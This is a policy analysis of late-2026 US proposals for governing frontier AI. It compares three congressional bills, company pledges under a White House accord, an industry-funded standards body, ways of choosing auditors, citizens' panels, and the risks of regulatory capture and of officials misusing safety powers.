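By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and which decisions must wait for a test.

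Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers and testers would probably have more say over what counts as safe enough.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government-written standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight.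 Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

MONITOR's approval requirement concerns release, so it would not stop the hypothetical company from giving an improved model to its research staff alone. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test the model before the staff used it. The research director could still argue that the update was too small to count as a new deployment, but would have to persuade a government evaluator working in the same building.

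Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At the rate Anthropic has revised its policy since 2023, the company would publish about four more versions in those 18 months.

The proposals are still changing. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version varied developers' duties by size and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, Obernolte, who had led the original bill, was not formally supporting Trahan's revision, and none of the three proposals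 would override stronger state laws.

### Who would control a federal regulator

A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to elected officials and the courts. The president appoints the Commerce Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them, courts can overturn the department's decisions, and Congress can rewrite the law. No other candidate for setting the scope does as well on the tests of legitimacy and accountability.

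But the same chain lets a president decide how seriously the regulator takes its work. In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Even with the power to block a model, a Commerce Secretary who agreed with him could choose never to use it.

The other difficulty is expertise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a plan to require frontier releases to pass a government check. It warns that the check would be binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

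The number of testers the government needs depends on the scope. Suppose five developers each produced six models a year and each test took one team four weeks. That would be 120 weeks of work, or two and a half teams if each worked 48 weeks a year. If the law also covered significant in-house updates, and each company made 24 of them a year, the government would need ten more teams. Without them, tests would be delayed or rushed. Legislators who widen the scope without paying for more staff may therefore get worse tests of the most dangerous models.

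The same review points out that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a private market of assessors built from scratch. This favours the SAFE draft's approach over the other two bills', at least while there are so few developers.

Meta has suggested giving officials information without the power to decide. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Meta would lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but opposes review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Under this plan, officials would learn about dangerous abilities early but could not stop a release if the company disagreed with them.

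### Dario Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to take over some decisions that his company now makes. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

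Most existing rules become strict at release, but this waiting period would apply to in-house research. It also goes further than Anthropic's own plans for automated research, which fits the company's argument that it can't safely slow down alone. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Much would depend on who judged whether a model was "much stronger". If developers did, the dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold would probably recur, with a launch schedule at stake each time. An evaluator with employee-like access would be better placed to judge. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators, but it could presumably end the arrangement unless a law required it.

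### The Joint Commitment

For now, the White House prefers promises from companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the title does not limit the accord to future systems.

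The text commits signatories to adopting internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to giving the staff responsible enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. It also commits them to outside evaluation and to having an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding." In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad and notes that the parties announced no means of enforcement.

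In one respect, the accord covers more than California's law, which did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Under the accord, a signatory should stop its models from hacking other systems whether or not anyone is hurt. But no official could penalise a signatory for breaking this promise.

The accord originally set no dates. In early December, the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

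- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

These deadlines cover setting up the system but not its results, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company sets its own standards for the controls, so it can also choose how dangerous a model must be before a control applies. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

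In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) largely welcomes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The December deadlines partly support Londono's view, because officials obtained them within about ten weeks and without a vote in Congress. But the deadlines could disappear as quickly, because the companies can withdraw and a later administration may lose interest.

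### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

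Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to attract leading specialists and buy large amounts of computation for its tests. Industry funding would address the shortage of expertise that worries people about CAISI, but it would also give the companies leverage over the body. If one developer voluntarily contributed $60 million of a $200 million budget, the body's managers would have to consider the risk of layoffs before failing that developer's model. A compulsory fee would remove most of this pressure.

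FINRA is called a self-regulator, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The commission must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, can amend those rules itself and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. An AI body staffed and funded like FINRA but without this supervision would leave the companies in control of the scope.

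Google's version, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, would have a government supervisor. Developers would certify themselves to the organisation before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as certification, not as a discretionary government power to block models. The developer would therefore still be the first to judge whether a model was significantly more capable, as Google was in February when it decided whether its Deep Think update was a "material" improvement. The organisation would need a way to challenge that judgement before release, or its experts would often be involved too late.

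### Who chooses the auditor

The Joint Commitment gives each signatory until the end of December to hire an auditor, and some people who run audits have objected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect the public and keep competitors from undercutting careful auditors. Both pieces come from firms that could win business under strict rules for auditors, but their worry is reasonable because companies could choose undemanding auditors.

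Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random. Suppose five firms are qualified and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses for itself can hire the lenient firm every year. With random assignment, it has a one in five chance of getting that firm in any year and a one in 25 chance of getting it two years in a row. The lenient firm also gains nothing by being lenient, since it can't attract clients that way.

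Random assignment works only if there are enough good firms, and few people outside the developers have experience testing frontier models. Whoever keeps the list of qualified firms would also gain considerable power. A developer with influence over the list could affect who audits it without choosing the auditor directly.

Auditors can usually apply the scope but not set it. Under Google's proposal, established audit firms would at first check each year whether a company had followed its own stated process. Like the auditors in Illinois, they would not judge whether the company's thresholds were sensible. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills could do more if the regulator gave them something to test against. They too would need protection from the companies whose models they judged.

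### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes on about 1,100 statements. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two organisations' paper on the project, describes how Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on them. Only about half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own principles.

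The trial showed that members of the public can produce rules specific enough to train a model on, and that their rules would differ from a developer's. But it gave them no authority, since Anthropic and its partner chose the question, selected and combined the statements, and were free to ignore the result. The participants were also deciding how a chatbot should behave, which is a more familiar subject than the risk of a biological attack.

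A citizens' panel could still help with the value judgements involved in setting a capability threshold, such as the 10 percent chance in Karnofsky's weapons example. It could hear from biologists, police and patients who might benefit from medical AI, then keep that figure or choose another. Developers or government testers would have to work out whether a model exceeded it.

If such a panel had 1,000 randomly chosen members, the share who favour a stricter limit would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the share in the population. With 100 members, the margin would be about 10 points, but it would be much easier to give them all a week of evidence and argument. A legislature could use the smaller panel for advice and make the final decision itself, so that voters could remove those responsible if the decision proved to be a bad one.

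The candidates differ in what they could decide and in who could stop them.

| Candidate | Power over scope | Expertise | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator, SAFE draft | Writes standards, tests before release or in-house use, and can block models | Government evaluators inside companies; CAISI would need to grow | President, Congress and courts |
| Federal regulator, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Can block models; under MONITOR, must approve each release | Independent verification organisations | President, Congress and courts |
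| Joint Commitment signatories | Write and apply their own standards for controls | Their own staff and the auditors they hire | Nobody outside, though the White House can press them |
| Industry standards body, Google's version | Receives developers' certificates before major releases | Specialists paid for by industry | Government supervisor; funders have informal influence |
| Independent auditor | Judges whether a company followed its process | Audit skills; experience of frontier models is scarce | The client, unless someone else assigns the auditor |
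| Citizens' panel | Could recommend levels of acceptable risk | Depends on expert witnesses | The organiser, and whoever decides whether to adopt the result |

### Rules that suit the largest developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can use that control to burden smaller rivals or to keep the rules weak for everyone.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, alleged in September that the dominant American labs were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed, as The Straits Times quoted him, "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

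Cohere also had the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 comparison of safety frameworks. This gives Gomez a reason to resist rules based on what the leading companies already do. But it also supports his complaint, because such rules would require far more new work from Cohere than from the companies that helped write them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had already mentioned in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation led to such accusations. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since the same law could serve both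 safety and the company's lead.

The scope of the waiting period would determine whether it protects Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model in January and a rival matches it 90 days later. If every company must wait 90 days before using such a model for research, Anthropic starts in April and the rival in July, so Anthropic keeps its lead. If the wait applies only to a model much stronger than any existing one, the rival's model is exempt because Anthropic's is already as strong. Both companies then start in April, and Anthropic loses its lead. Legislators could reasonably suspect capture if Anthropic lobbied for the wider rule, although they might want that rule anyway to stop several companies from automating research at once.

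The evidence that developers try to weaken rules is more direct. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to block than under existing law. Amodei's November outline would give the government more power than that criticism suggests. But an outline commits a company to less than bill text does, so Anthropic's lobbying on the three current proposals will be better evidence of what it wants.

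One way to ease the burden on rivals is to exempt small developers. California does this for most of its duties, and the July version of FRONTIER did so in part. Another is to give companies such as Cohere a formal role in drafting. The large developers have also disagreed too much so far to impose a common programme.

The risk of industry capture is a weak argument for leaving scope to developers, because a company that writes, applies and amends its own commitments already controls all the rules. An outside body under heavy industry influence might do no better, but its critics could at least use hearings, drafts and votes to oppose it. The argument has more force against a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws, because the public could then lose protection it already had. None of the three proposals now in Congress would do that.

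### Safety powers used for other purposes

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can go wrong when the government has more power than the developer. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

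Two courts then ruled differently on two related designations. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

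That reasoning creates a problem for safety frameworks, which rely on the same ability. A developer that promises to withdraw a dangerous model or add safeguards to it must be able to influence the model after a customer starts using it. If officials can treat that ability as a threat, a developer may hesitate to promise such measures to anyone who sells to the government.

A regulator with power to block releases could put similar pressure on a company. The regulator might delay a model because its developer had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's model despite poor test results. Even if the developer later won in court, a delay of several months could cost it most of the model's commercial value. This risk applies particularly to the SAFE draft's emergency orders, because officials would need to act before a court could hear much evidence.

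However, the Pentagon acted without any of the proposed AI safety laws, so refusing to create a safety regulator would not have protected Anthropic. Officials can also influence releases informally. Hashim and colleagues think that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could list the grounds for refusing a model, require officials to publish their reasons and set a short deadline for appeals. A company that suspected retaliation could then compare the decision with the test results, which is much harder with a private request from the White House.

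Dividing the work also makes misuse harder. If one body tested models and another decided whether to block them, officials who wanted to punish a company would have to explain why they had ignored a favourable report. Keeping state and European rules would help when federal officials were too lenient. If a Commerce Secretary approved a friend's dangerous model, California's Attorney General could still enforce the developer's own framework, and the European Commission could restrict the model's access to the EU market.
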